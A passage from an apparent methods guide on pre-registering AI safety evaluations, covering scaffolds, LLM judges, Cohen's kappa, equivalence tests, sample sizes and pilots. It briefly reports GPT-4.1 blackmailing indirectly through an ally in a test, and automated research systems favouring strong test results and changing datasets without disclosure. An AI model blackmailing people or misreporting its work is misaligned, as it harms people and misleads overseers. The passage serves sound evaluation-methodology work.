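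| Element | What can go wrong if it stays open | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Model, provider and access date | She tries several versions and reports one | The paper names only a family, such as "GPT-4" |
| Prompts | She rewords them until the effect appears | The paper paraphrases the prompt, or the logs contain other wordings |
| Temperature and seeds | She repeats the run until chance favours her | The number of runs differs between conditions, or the choice of seeds has no explanation |
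| Token limits | One condition has more room to answer | Many answers in one condition end exactly at the limit |
| Retries | The software repeats refused requests until the model answers | The logs contain more requests than the paper has answers |
| Parsing | The parser can't read the format that one condition tends to produce | The share of unreadable answers is missing or differs between conditions |
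| Scorer | She changes the definition of "unsafe" after reading the answers | The scores don't match the reader's own judgment of a few answers |
| Exclusions | She drops whichever answers weaken the effect | The numbers analysed don't add up to the number run |
| Analysis code | She picks the statistical test afterwards | The registered code gives a different result on the published data |

Vaccaro's template has a field for sharing the analysis code, but it is safer to register the code itself after running it on made-up data. A written description can be ambiguous. For example, "We will compare the two rates" could describe a test that pairs the two answers to each scenario or one that ignores the pairing, and the two tests can give different p-values.

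Retries are easy to overlook because software often makes them automatically. If a model refuses a scenario half the time and the software retries up to three times after a refusal, it will record a refusal only about 6% of the time (0.5^4). This drop in refusals is a real effect of the scaffold if the retry loop is part of the scaffold being sold, but an artefact if the loop is part of the evaluator's test software and runs in only one condition.

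A token limit can determine a result by itself. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (Xu and Chen, 2026) reports four pre-registered studies of the prompts, limits and parsers around small language models. Qwen3-1.7B scored 2.5% on difficult multiple-choice questions when it had 512 tokens for its reasoning and answer together. With reasoning switched off and a limit of 1,500 tokens, it scored 39.2%. The 512-token limit cut off 97% of the outputs, and the scorer marked any answer it could not parse as wrong. A reader who saw only the two scores might conclude that reasoning makes the model worse.

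Even a temperature of zero, the least random setting, does not guarantee identical text. When Xu and Chen sent the same requests to the same model on two types of graphics card, about 58% of the outputs differed in at least one token. Accuracy never changed by more than one percentage point, and all nine conclusions they rechecked stayed the same. The evaluator can therefore promise only that her requests will be identical.

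### Language models as judges

The scaffold experiment produces 3,000 answers, so the evaluator will probably use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's outputs. She also has to fix the judge's version, prompt, temperature, token limit and parser. Small changes to the judge's prompt can matter. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026), rearranging the clauses of a labelling prompt while keeping its meaning shifted the results by 8 to 28 percentage points compared with other wordings. Replacing words with synonyms shifted them by only 3 points.

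The judge's prompt also determines what counts as misbehaviour. The post *Prism automating science of evals research* describes a test in which a model can blackmail someone. Minor changes to the test prompt led GPT-4.1 to use more indirect methods, such as telling an ally to do the blackmailing. The test's scorer missed this because it counted only emails in which the model mentioned its leverage directly to the victim. A researcher who used that scorer to compare the two prompts could have reported a fall in blackmail when only the method had changed.

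How much judges can be trusted seems to depend on the task. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four safety judges with 6,642 human labels of answers to harmful requests. Many of the answers came from attacks meant to get past a model's refusals. The judges' accuracy often fell nearly to chance. These answers were hard to judge, though, because people labelled only those that another automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. Accuracy would presumably be higher on all answers, including plain refusals.

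In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) found much better performance on an easier task. They tested 60 judge designs, combining ten models, three levels of prompt detail and two levels of reasoning effort. Each judge graded 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. The designs averaged 96.5% accuracy, and the worst scored 92.7%. These figures may overstate the judges' accuracy, because the researchers treated the majority verdict as the truth wherever at least 90% of the designs agreed.

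The judge's prompt had little effect on its accuracy but a large effect on the direction of its errors. With a minimal prompt, 81% of the errors were wrong answers that the judge accepted, compared with 52% for a long, detailed prompt. At an error rate of 3.5%, that difference changes the measured share of correct answers by about two percentage points, as much as the whole effect in the invented scaffold experiment. An evaluator who could choose between the two prompts after seeing the results could create or remove an effect of that size if the judge's errors were concentrated in one condition.

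### Checking a judge against human labels

Vaugrante and Hagendorff cite an analysis of text-generation research in which fewer than 8% of the studies that used an LLM judge explicitly validated it against human judgment. To check her own judge, the evaluator has people label a random sample of, say, 200 answers and compares their labels with the judge's.

| | Humans: unsafe | Humans: safe | Total |
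|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Judge: safe | 6 | 174 | 180 |
| Total | 16 | 184 | 200 |

The judge and the humans agree on 184 of the 200 answers, or 92%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a judge that called every answer safe would also agree with the humans on 184. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

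Here pₒ is the observed agreement, 0.92, and pₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the humans labelled answers independently, each at their own overall rates. The humans labelled 8% of the answers unsafe and the judge 10%. By chance, both would label 0.08 × 0.10 = 0.008 of the answers unsafe and 0.92 × 0.90 = 0.828 safe, so pₑ is 0.836. Kappa is then (0.92 − 0.836) / (1 − 0.836) = 0.51. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance, which is what the judge that labels every answer safe gets.

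This estimate is rough because the sample has only 16 unsafe answers. A simple approximation gives a 95% interval of 0.28 to 0.74, so she would need more labels to tell whether the judge passes a threshold such as 0.6.

Kappa also doesn't show whether the judge makes the same errors in both conditions. Suppose 100 of the answers came from each condition, and the humans found 8 unsafe answers in each. If the judge missed 3 of the 8 in each condition, and all 10 of its false alarms came from the scaffold condition, it would mark 5 answers unsafe without the scaffold and 15 with it, a difference of 10 points where the humans found no difference. She should therefore register a limit on the judge's error rates in each condition as well as a minimum kappa, and say what she will do if the judge fails to meet either.

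Human labelling needs rules too. In *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three students who did not know the paper's topic labelled the answers, and a majority vote settled disagreements. The scaffold evaluator should also hide from her labellers which condition each answer came from.

A majority rule can also work for judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that combining three judges based on different models reduced the average deviation from human ratings of toxicity and sentiment by 35 to 37%. But judges can refuse to score an answer, and the answers they refuse may well be the most dangerous. The evaluator's plan might therefore send these answers to the human labellers rather than drop them.

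### How often the annotator changes the conclusion

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a study reaches a different conclusion because a language model labelled its data. The team took 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies. One task was to decide whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing or right-wing. The texts already had reference labels, mostly from people. The team had 18 models label them again, with five to seven prompts per task, and collected 13 million labels.

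They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups of texts, for example that Conservative manifestos contain more right-wing economic positions than Labour ones. They ran each test with the reference labels and again with the labels from each combination of model and prompt. A combination led to a wrong conclusion if its labels produced a significant difference where the reference labels did not, produced none where the reference labels did, or reversed the direction of the difference.

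About 31% of the conclusions were wrong with the most capable models, and about 50% with the smallest. These averages give equal weight to hypotheses with and without a significant difference in the reference labels. Missed differences were more common than false positives. A researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing among combinations. For 94.4% of the hypotheses without a difference, at least one combination produced a false positive. For hypotheses with a difference, at least one combination hid it in 98.1% of cases and reversed it in 68.3%.

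The 31% figure is probably not a good estimate of the risk in a safety experiment today, because the models date from 2025 or earlier and the tasks are not about safety. The error rate also approached 70% for hypotheses with p-values near 0.05. In that range, a few changed labels can change whether a result is significant, and the reference result is itself fragile. More accurate models had lower error rates, but Baumann and colleagues found no model that avoided these errors entirely. Prompt design accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk. They recommend pre-registering the model and prompt and reporting every combination tried.

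### A strict freeze and its exceptions

The four studies by Xu and Chen began with an apparent success from an automated search for better settings around a small model tuned on data about ageing. Results seemed to improve if the software repeated a question with reasoning switched off whenever the model had used up nearly all its tokens. The improvement also appeared on a second set of questions. Later audits found that the starting settings had produced no readable answer to any of 556 questions, so the baseline was very easy to beat. The software had also been sending the model the correct answers as part of the conversation. The second test could not reveal this because it used the same software.

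For the new studies, Xu and Chen froze the requests, scoring and decision rules before they ran any of the questions reserved for the main tests. After that, they allowed a change only if it left the parsing, scoring, order of calls and every byte of the requests the same. Each such change also needed a written note and a dry run showing that the software still produced the same requests. Any other change needed a new registration.

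They nevertheless waived a stopping rule once, for one stage of the first study. A check on one model's reasoning switch had stopped a run, and they let the run continue while the check only recorded failures. In that run they were deliberately sending the model the correct answers to find out whether a repeat test would expose the defect, so the main comparisons of settings did not depend on it. They had also seen no accuracy figures by then. They therefore probably did not waive the rule to get a result they liked, but the data came from a run that the plan would have stopped.

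Other exceptions were harder to assess. In the third study, they changed a similar check so that it no longer stopped the searches for better prompts, and 7 of 96,006 calls failed it. They acknowledge that the frozen code would have halted some of these searches, and that nobody knows which prompts would then have been selected. They also found that the code did not always match the plan. The plan defined a warning flag for searches that had accepted no new proposal, but the code raised it whenever a search ended with its starting prompt. As a result, the code flagged 4 of 16 searches, none of which met the plan's definition. No conclusion depended on the flag, but a plan should say whether its text or the code takes precedence when they differ.

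Freezing a pipeline also freezes any mistakes in it. Xu and Chen inserted known defects one at a time and tested whether a repeat on other data would reproduce the distorted result. It did in 9 of the 20 cases they could evaluate, though in 7 of those the design largely determined the quantity they were testing. Three checks exposed the leaked answers in the original software: reading the inputs, comparing the number of tokens sent with the number expected, and comparing the model with one that always gives the same answer. An evaluator can run all three before freezing the pipeline.

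### Hosted models that change or disappear

Xu and Chen could freeze so much because they ran downloadable models on machines they controlled. An evaluator who tests a company's hosted model controls only her own requests. Vaccaro warns that a provider may change how a model behaves without changing its name. *A Coin Flip for Safety* excluded proprietary models partly because companies often update or withdraw them without notice. It also found that submitting harmful requests for judgment frequently led to account suspensions, which could cut an experiment short even if the model never changed.

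The evaluator can't prevent any of this, but her plan can limit the damage. She should run the two conditions for each scenario one after the other, in random order, and finish within a few days. If she instead ran every scenario without the scaffold one week and with it the next, she couldn't tell an effect of the scaffold from a silent update. She can also send a fixed set of test requests before, during and after the experiment, and register how large a change in the answers would lead her to analyse the later runs separately. The test requests would reveal a large change in how often the model refuses, for example, but could miss a change that affects only a few kinds of scenario.

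Xu and Chen had a rule like this for hardware changes. During the second study, their account ran out of money and the rented machine shut down, so they had to move to another graphics card of the same type. Following the plan, they repeated 900 calls for each of three models, found the outputs identical token for token, and continued. A hosted model would need a looser test because its answers can vary even when nothing has changed.

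If the provider withdraws the model before the evaluator has finished, she should not complete the experiment with its successor, because her estimand is defined for one version and running the remaining scenarios on the successor would measure another. She can register that she will analyse only the scenarios completed in both conditions, report that the sample is smaller than planned, and treat any run on the successor as a new study.

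Vaccaro encourages researchers who use proprietary models to archive every input and output. If a model is later withdrawn, others can still repeat the parsing, exclusions and scoring, although they can't collect new answers. A hosted judge model can also be withdrawn, so evaluators should save its verdicts too, or use a judge they can download and keep.

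## Setting the sample size and the decision rules

The evaluator has fixed what she will run and how she will score it, but she still has to decide how many scenarios are enough and what she will conclude from each possible result. If she leaves the conclusions open, she can call a two-point rise alarming or dismiss it as noise, depending on what she expected.

### What a non-significant result leaves open

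Suppose she has only 200 scenarios, and the scaffold really raises the rate of unsafe answers from 6% to 9%. On the assumptions worked out below, her test would detect the rise about 23% of the time. The other 77% of the time, p would be above 0.05, and she might report that the scaffold had no significant effect on safety, even though the company would have learned almost nothing about it.

*Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) explains that a non-significant result can mean that no meaningful difference exists, or that the study was too small or too noisy to detect one. The p-value doesn't distinguish between the two cases. Researchers often overlook this. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a count from one psychology journal in which about 38% of the articles with non-significant results concluded that there was no effect.

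### Two one-sided tests

The evaluator can test whether a difference is smaller than her equivalence margin, which is 3 percentage points in this example, though no test can show that it is exactly zero. An equivalence test assumes that the difference is at least as large as the margin and looks for evidence against that assumption, whereas an ordinary test assumes no difference.

In the usual procedure, two one-sided tests (TOST), she first assumes that the scaffold raises the rate of unsafe answers by 3 points or more, and checks whether she can reject that at the 5% level. Then she assumes that it lowers the rate by 3 points or more and checks again. If she can reject both assumptions, she concludes that the difference lies between −3 and +3. The true difference can't be both above +3 and below −3, so at most one rejection could be a mistake, and she doesn't have to divide the 5% between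 the tests.

As a shortcut, she can compute a 90% confidence interval for the difference and conclude equivalence if the whole interval lies inside ±3. This always gives the same answer. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test allows a 5% error rate in its own direction.

### Choosing and defending the margin

A poorly chosen margin weakens the conclusion. Tomek and colleagues suggest asking what the smallest result is that would change practice. They accept that people will answer differently, as long as the researcher states and justifies her answer. Medicine has some well-grounded margins. *Making 'null effects' informative* gives the example of back pain rated on a 100 mm scale, where a 9 mm change is enough for patients to say they feel slightly better rather than the same.

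Recent studies of language models mostly defend their margins by comparison with other numbers.

- *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) uses 5 points to compare eight models with similar scores, because the gap between them and another group of models was 30 to 48 points.
- *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses 3 points on a 100-point quality scale. That is about a fifth of a standard deviation, and less than human raters typically disagree by.

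Both also report results for other margins, so readers can apply a stricter or more lenient one. A difference that is small compared with the noise between raters can still matter a great deal if it affects millions of conversations.

A safety evaluator would do better to start from the consequences. If users send 10,000 dangerous requests a month, a rise of 3 points means 300 more unsafe answers, a 50% increase if the base rate is 6%. She could perhaps defend that for requests about parking fines, but hardly for requests about explosives. With a 3-point margin, she also has to be willing to call a true rise of 2.9 points negligible. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) acknowledges a similar problem. It used 5 points both as the threshold for an effect that counts and as the equivalence margin, so its finding of equivalence left room for an effect about as large as the one it tested for.

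Lakens proposes that psychologists with no theoretical or practical basis for a margin use the smallest effect their sample could reliably detect. This would be a bad rule for safety, because an evaluator who collected less data could call a larger rise negligible. With 200 scenarios, the narrowest margin that gives an 80% chance of showing equivalence is about 7 points, and with fewer scenarios it would be wider.

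Many claims of equivalence come with no margin. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) ran a pre-registered audit of claims that a compressed model (one made smaller so that it needs fewer computing resources) performs as well as the original. None of the 16 eligible claims had a numerical margin stated in advance. Singh says that readers therefore can't check these claims, but doesn't call any of them false.

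### How many pairs she needs

Each scenario gives a pair of answers. The difference d is +1 if only the answer with the scaffold is unsafe, −1 if only the answer without it is, and 0 if the two agree. Since d² is 1 for every pair that differs and 0 for the rest, the variance of d is

Var(d) = q − Δ²

where q is the share of pairs that differ and Δ is the mean difference. Δ² is tiny here, so the standard error of her estimate with n pairs is close to √(q/n).

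She has to guess q before she has the data, and Singh's figures are a rough guide. They cover 1,707 comparisons of a compressed model with its original on the same test questions. The median share of questions that one model got right and the other got wrong was 12%, and the middle half of the comparisons ranged from 6.4% to 22.5%. These figures are about correct answers rather than safe ones, so results from similar scenarios would be a better basis if she has any. Suppose she settles on 12%.

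Power is the probability that a test detects an effect of a given size. A two-sided test at the 5% level is significant when the estimate is more than 1.960 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to clear that line 80% of the time, the true difference has to lie another 0.842 standard errors beyond it. To detect 3 points, she therefore needs a standard error of 0.03/2.802, and solving for n gives

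n = (1.960 + 0.842)² × 0.12 / 0.03² ≈ 1,047

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the general version of this formula. It can be refined slightly. If the difference really is 3 points, the variance is 0.12 − 0.03² = 0.1191, and that value belongs with the 0.842:

n = (1.960 × √0.12 + 0.842 × √0.1191)² / 0.03² ≈ 1,045

She has 1,500 scenarios, which is comfortably more. The standard error is then √(0.12/1,500) = 0.0089, or about 0.9 points.

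She can show equivalence only if the 90% interval fits inside ±3 points. The interval extends 1.645 × 0.894 = 1.47 points on either side of the estimate, so the estimate must be within 1.53 points of zero, which is 1.71 standard errors. If the true difference is zero, that happens about 91% of the time.

This figure is the best case. If the scaffold raises the rate by 1 point, which she would consider negligible, her chance of showing equivalence falls to 72%. If the difference is zero but 22.5% of the pairs differ instead of 12%, her chance is 58%. A narrower margin also requires more pairs. Lakens's formula gives the following numbers of pairs for 80% power when the true difference is zero.

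| Margin | Pairs needed (12% differ) |
|---|---|
| ±3 points | 1,142 |
| ±2 points | 2,570 |
| ±1 point | 10,277 |

With the ±2-point margin that Gringras used in the scaffold study, 1,500 pairs would give the evaluator only 45% power. Singh's ready-made sample-size tables list 1,855 pairs for a ±2-point margin and 12% disagreement, with a stated power of 80%. If the true difference is zero, the actual power is about 60%, because the estimate can miss the margin on either side and the formula behind the tables allows for a miss on only one.

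Pairing helps less in her experiment than usual. In Singh's data, treating the two sets of answers as independent would have required about four times as many questions. Here, treating them as independent would raise the variance only from 0.12 to 0.13, because unsafe answers are rare and mostly occur in different scenarios in the two conditions.

### Three results under one rule

Her rule combines the ordinary test with the equivalence test. She concludes that there is a difference if the 95% interval excludes zero, and that any difference is negligible if the 90% interval lies inside ±3. Here is what she would conclude from three estimates, each with a standard error of 0.894 points.

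| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | −0.5 to 2.5 | −0.8 to 2.8 | Equivalent within ±3 points |
| +1.6 | 0.1 to 3.1 | −0.2 to 3.4 | Inconclusive |
| +2.0 | 0.5 to 3.5 | 0.2 to 3.8 | Different from zero, size unresolved |

The estimate of 2.0 comes from the invented results, where 105 scenarios drew an unsafe answer only with the scaffold and 75 only without it. From this she can conclude that the scaffold makes unsafe answers more common, but not whether the rise is smaller than 3 points. With an estimate of 1.6 she could conclude neither, although an ordinary write-up would probably have reported it as "no significant difference" (p = 0.07). The two estimates are less than half a standard error apart, so she should report the intervals as well as the verdicts.

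A larger experiment could produce a fourth outcome, a rise that is statistically significant but negligible by her standard. With 6,000 scenarios and an estimate of 1.5, for example, the 95% interval would run from 0.6 to 2.4.

Running both tests doesn't raise her error rate, because she can wrongly announce a difference only if the true difference is zero, and wrongly announce equivalence only if it is 3 points or more. These error rates hold only if she analyses the results once, when all 1,500 pairs are in.

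### Repeated answers and related scenarios

The calculation treats the 1,500 pairs as independent. Suppose she had written only 300 scenarios and run each of them five times in both conditions. She would still have 1,500 pairs, but five pairs from one scenario tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than five pairs from different scenarios. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect,

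1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of pairs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between pairs from the same scenario. If ρ is 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, and her 1,500 pairs are worth about 680 independent ones. The standard error rises from 0.9 to 1.3 points. An estimate of 2.0 would no longer differ significantly from zero, and an estimate of 1.0 would no longer be equivalent.

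The simplest remedy is to average the five differences for each scenario and compute the standard error from the 300 averages. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, instead offers a bootstrap that resamples whole groups of related answers. More runs per scenario reduce the noise in each average, but Miller shows that further runs soon add little precision because they don't reduce the differences between scenarios. She needs no correction if she only wants to describe the 300 scenarios on her list.

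Different scenarios can also be related, for example if she made ten from one template by changing names and places. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on school mathematics problems. A small model's score on 100 problems varied between draws with a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The usual 95% intervals were no wider with 10 templates, and contained the true score only 51% of the time. Software tasks from the same project resembled each other much less than mathematics problems from the same template. The standard deviation was 9.0 points for 40 tasks from two projects, compared with 7.1 for 40 tasks drawn at random.

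Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data, and found them up to three times as large as the ordinary ones. They work badly with very few groups, because two templates provide little information about how templates differ. Qiu avoided this problem by estimating ρ from other questions beforehand and using the estimate to widen the intervals. On the mathematics problems, the wider intervals contained the true score 93 to 98% of the time. An evaluator who has to use templates should therefore register the number of templates as well as the number of scenarios.

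### Correcting for several hypotheses

The scaffold experiment has one primary test. Suppose the evaluator instead registers three separate confirmatory hypotheses, that the scaffold raises the rate of unsafe answers about cyberattacks, about fraud and about drugs. Three independent tests at the 5% level would have a 14% chance of at least one false positive if the scaffold had no effect. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, is to test each hypothesis at 5%/3 = 1.67%.

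Holm's procedure gives the same protection and detects more effects. She sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares each with a progressively looser threshold, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Suppose she gets 0.012 for cyberattacks, 0.021 for fraud and 0.060 for drugs.

| p-value | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | Supported |
| 0.021 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | Supported |
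| 0.060 | 0.05/1 = 0.05 | Not supported |

Bonferroni's correction would have supported only the hypothesis about cyberattacks. If the p-values had been 0.012, 0.030 and 0.040, she would have stopped at 0.030, so 0.040 would have failed too, even though it is below 0.05.

The looser thresholds are still safe. If k of the hypotheses are false, at least k hypotheses remain on the list when she reaches the first false one, so the threshold is at most 0.05/k. The chance that any of the k p-values for the false hypotheses falls below 0.05/k by luck is at most 5%.

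The procedure works only if she names the hypotheses in advance. She also needs an equivalence test for her third hypothesis before she can say that the scaffold has no meaningful effect on answers about drugs.

### Bands for the size of an effect

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) used rules of this kind to test whether 12 versions of four open models follow a scoring rule stated in the prompt. A prompt might offer 1 point for a correct answer, 0.75 for declining to answer and nothing for a wrong answer, so that answering gives a higher expected score only if the model is more than 75% likely to be right.

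According to Moon's largely self-attested record, the plan set effect-size bands before the main run. An estimate above one cut-off counted as a "clear yes", a 95% upper bound below a lower cut-off as a "clear no", and everything else as "in between". The plan separately used Holm's procedure to decide whether there was any effect at all.

| What Moon measured | Clear yes from | Clear no below | Result (95% interval) | Effect detected | Band |
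|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response to the threshold when the prompt states how likely the answer is to be correct (1 = follows the rule, 0 = ignores it) | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.037 (0.034 to 0.039) | Yes | Clear no |
| Whether models answer more often when their stated confidence is above the threshold | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.062 (0.029 to 0.095) | Yes | Clear no |
| Excess of correct answers declined, compared with following the model's own check of its answer | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.068 (0.012 to 0.122) | Yes | Clear yes |
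| The same, compared with the model's own forecast of whether it knows the answer | 0.05 | 0.02 | −0.059 (−0.119 to 0.005) | No | Clear no |

The top row shows why the bands are useful. Models responded to the stated threshold (p < 0.001), but at about 4% of the strength that the rule requires. Without the bands, a paper could have reported only that models respond. Before grading, Moon also added a stricter rule that a "clear yes" required the lower end of the interval to reach the cut-off, which moved the 0.068 result to "in between".

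Two of the decisions depended on the grader. The main grader was a language model, but Moon also regraded the answers with a simple program. The program looked for the expected answer in the text and counted a reply as a refusal to answer only if its first sentence contained a phrase such as "not sure". Under the program, the link with stated confidence was no longer detectable (−0.032), while the comparison with the model's forecast, which had shown no effect, showed one (+0.172).

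The program's grades were probably the less accurate ones. They agreed with human-checked labels on 84% of a random sample, compared with 97% for the main grader, and the program detected so few refusals that the forecast comparison could be computed for only four of the 12 versions. Moon nevertheless treats both results as fragile. A second language model agreed closely with the main grader, but Moon did not test whether using its grades would have changed either decision. An evaluator with two scorers should pre-register which one will be used for the decision and report the result from the other alongside it.

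Results in the middle band, between a clear yes and a clear no, also need a plan. Moon had written predictions for a later training experiment, but they covered only the cases where one model clearly responded to the threshold or clearly did not. The upper bound for that model's response was 0.108, just above the cut-off of 0.10, so none of the predictions applied.

Moon also used one-sided margins for that training experiment, allowing the extra training to lower the share of correct answers by at most 2 points. One trained version lost an estimated 1.2 points, but the lower bound was a loss of 2.7 points, so the claim that training caused no loss of knowledge failed. The scaffold evaluator could do the same if she only needs to rule out a rise in unsafe answers. If the true difference is zero, her chance of ruling out a 3-point rise would be about 96%, compared with 91% for the two-sided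 version.

Moon had fixed no equivalence margin for a later comparison of two ways of getting models to abstain. The methods differed by 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a 95% interval from −0.004 to 0.010. Despite the small difference, Moon called the result inconclusive rather than evidence of equivalence, because the better method's advantage over never answering was only 0.012.

### Decision rules without p-values

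Pre-registration doesn't require p-values. Tomek and colleagues note that a researcher can compare the 90% interval directly with the margin, and the evaluator can register that comparison as her decision rule.

She could also register a Bayesian criterion, such as calling the difference negligible if the probability that it lies within ±3 points is at least 95%. With a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible beforehand, that probability is 99% for an estimate of 1.0, 94% for 1.6 and 87% for 2.0. These results lead to the same conclusions as the equivalence test. But with a prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the probability for the estimate of 1.6 would rise to 98%, and she would call the difference negligible instead of inconclusive. The prior is a researcher degree of freedom, so she has to fix it in advance.

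She has a practical reason to consider this if her experiment is small. The formulas above rely on a normal approximation, which *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points. For grouped questions, the paper recommends a Bayesian model that includes the grouping. NIST likewise favours explicit statistical models, partly because they separate the sources of variation.

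An evaluator whose hypothesis is a forecast can register how much error she will allow. Qiu's study of templates made a forecast that could be judged this way. Qiu used 15 of the original mathematics questions to predict how much more the score would vary with 10 templates than with 100, then measured the ratio on the other 85 questions. The predicted ratio was 3.49 and the measured ratio was 3.52. A textbook formula that ignored the limited number of templates gave 2.77. An evaluator could register that a forecast succeeds if its error is below 5% and smaller than that of a simpler method.

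### What to conclude and what to do

All these rules concern what the evaluator may conclude. The company also has to decide whether to release the scaffold, which depends on the consequences of being wrong as well as on the evidence.

Suppose a month's delay is enough to fix a scaffold that raises unsafe answers by more than 3 points, and releasing it unfixed would do 20 times as much damage as the delay. Delaying is then the better choice whenever the probability of such a rise exceeds 1 in 20. If the release would do only 10 times as much damage as the delay, the threshold would be 1 in 10. The probabilities below again assume a flat prior.

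| Estimate | Conclusion | Probability of a rise above 3 points | Action if damage is 20 times the cost of delay | Action if 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1.0 | Equivalent | 1% | Release | Release |
| +1.6 | Inconclusive | 6% | Delay | Release |
| +2.0 | Different, size unresolved | 13% | Delay | Delay |

The inconclusive result leads to different actions, both reasonable. If the evaluator had only one rule for interpreting the result and deciding what to do, a company in a hurry could press her to call 1.6 "equivalent" so that it could release the scaffold. With separate rules, the company can release it and admit that the evidence was inconclusive. It should also write down the action rule before the test, since a delay tends to look worse once the launch date is near.

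The choice of default also affects how much data the company will want to collect. If it releases the scaffold unless the test shows a significant rise, a small experiment suits it, because a small experiment will probably not show one. But a small experiment won't help the company if the evaluator has to show equivalence before release. With 200 scenarios, the 90% interval would extend 4 points on either side of the estimate, so it could never fit inside ±3.

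## Dividing the work into pilot, checks and confirmatory run

The evaluator's sample size depends on a guess that 12% of the pairs will differ. She also doesn't know whether her scenarios draw any unsafe answers, or whether the scaffold, the judge and the parser work together. She can find out with a pilot, which is a preliminary run for building and checking the experiment. She can then register her plan before she collects the data for the confirmatory test.

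### What a pilot can decide

In the pilot she may change anything. She can reword the scaffold's prompts, replace scenarios that the model always refuses, and look for faults like the leaked answers that Xu and Chen found in their software. She can also roughly estimate the share of pairs that differ. If 12 of 100 pilot pairs differ, the 95% interval for the true share is 7% to 20%, so she could need anywhere from about 600 to 1,700 pairs to detect a 3-point rise. She should plan for the upper part of that range or run a larger pilot.

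She can't determine the size of the effect from a pilot this small. With 100 pairs, the standard error of the difference is 3.5 points, so she could easily measure a true rise of 1.5 points as +5 or −2. If she assumed the true rise was 5 points, she would plan for 377 pairs and have about a 13% chance of detecting the actual 1.5-point rise.

She has to keep the pilot data out of the test because she used them to choose the design. Suppose she tries four versions of the scaffold's prompt on 500 scenarios and keeps the one with the largest rise in unsafe answers. If no version has any effect and the noise in the four results is independent, the largest measured rise will still average about 1.6 percentage points. If she then runs that version on 1,000 new scenarios and pools the results with the pilot, her chance of wrongly announcing a rise is 6.7%, compared with 2.5% if she analyses only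 the new scenarios. She may keep the version she picked, but a rise confirmed with the worst of four prompts doesn't show what a typical prompt would do.

### New samples, new items and new models

Researchers can mean three different things when they say that they confirmed a result on new data.

| New data | Protects against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| New answers to the same scenarios | A lucky draw of answers | Whether the result depends on those scenarios |
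| New scenarios | A result that holds only for the scenarios in the pilot | Whether other models behave the same way |
| A new model | A peculiarity of one model | Whether the scenarios share a flaw |

In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) compared how strongly Gemma 4 12B represents a whistleblower's possible motives internally with how highly it rates those motives when asked. They used a pilot to choose which layers of the network to read, then registered the analysis and generated 200 new simulated respondents per condition, who read the same scenario as in the pilot. Every comparison came out within 0.02 of its pilot value, on a scale where 1 is the level for texts that state the motive outright. Random variation between respondents therefore can't explain their result. But agreement this close is almost guaranteed when the model and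 the scenario stay the same, so it provides little evidence about whether the result would hold for another scenario.

New items can be a much harder test. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal states to predict whether their answers to factual questions were correct. When a model repeated a wrong answer, the classifier's score tended to rise in all 24 combinations of model and data set. But Tran had trained the classifier on the same questions. On questions it had not seen, the pattern held for only two of the six models Tran rechecked.

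*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes an even stricter test, using a new model that didn't exist when the researcher registered the plan. The scaffold experiment makes a claim about one model, so new scenarios are the right choice there. The evaluator should write them before she registers the plan and run none of them until afterwards.

### Reporting how much was tried

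Vaccaro doesn't regard fifteen attempts at a prompt as misconduct. Prompts need development, but a reader who knows about the fifteen can judge how likely it is that the author selected the prompt for its result. The evaluator's registration could include an entry like this:

> We tried 9 versions of the scaffold's prompt and 2 judge prompts on 3 models, in 41 runs. We had already seen the difference in unsafe answers when we made 6 of the changes. We kept version 7 because it produced the fewest tool failures. The repository contains the logs of all 41 runs.

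She should take these numbers from the request logs, not from memory, especially if an AI agent did some of the work. If she asks an agent to "get the experiment working", it may run dozens of configurations overnight, and she should count all of them.

### Whether AI research systems p-hack

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested two systems that carry out a research project from idea to paper, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. They invented a task so that the underlying models couldn't have seen it in training. The systems had to develop a method for deciding whether a string of coloured shapes obeys a hidden rule. Neither system trained on the test data, and the team found no sign that either chose its metrics to make its results look better. But when selecting which experiments to write up, both favoured those with strong test scores,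 even when the training or validation results were weak. This is p-hacking in effect, though it comes from how the developers built the selection step and needs no intention to deceive. Both systems also sometimes made their own data sets, or used only part of the ones supplied, without mentioning it in the papers they wrote.

These problems were hard to detect from the finished paper alone. When Luo and colleagues had a language model try, it classified papers correctly 51% of the time, about as good as guessing. Its accuracy was 74% when it also had the logs and code.

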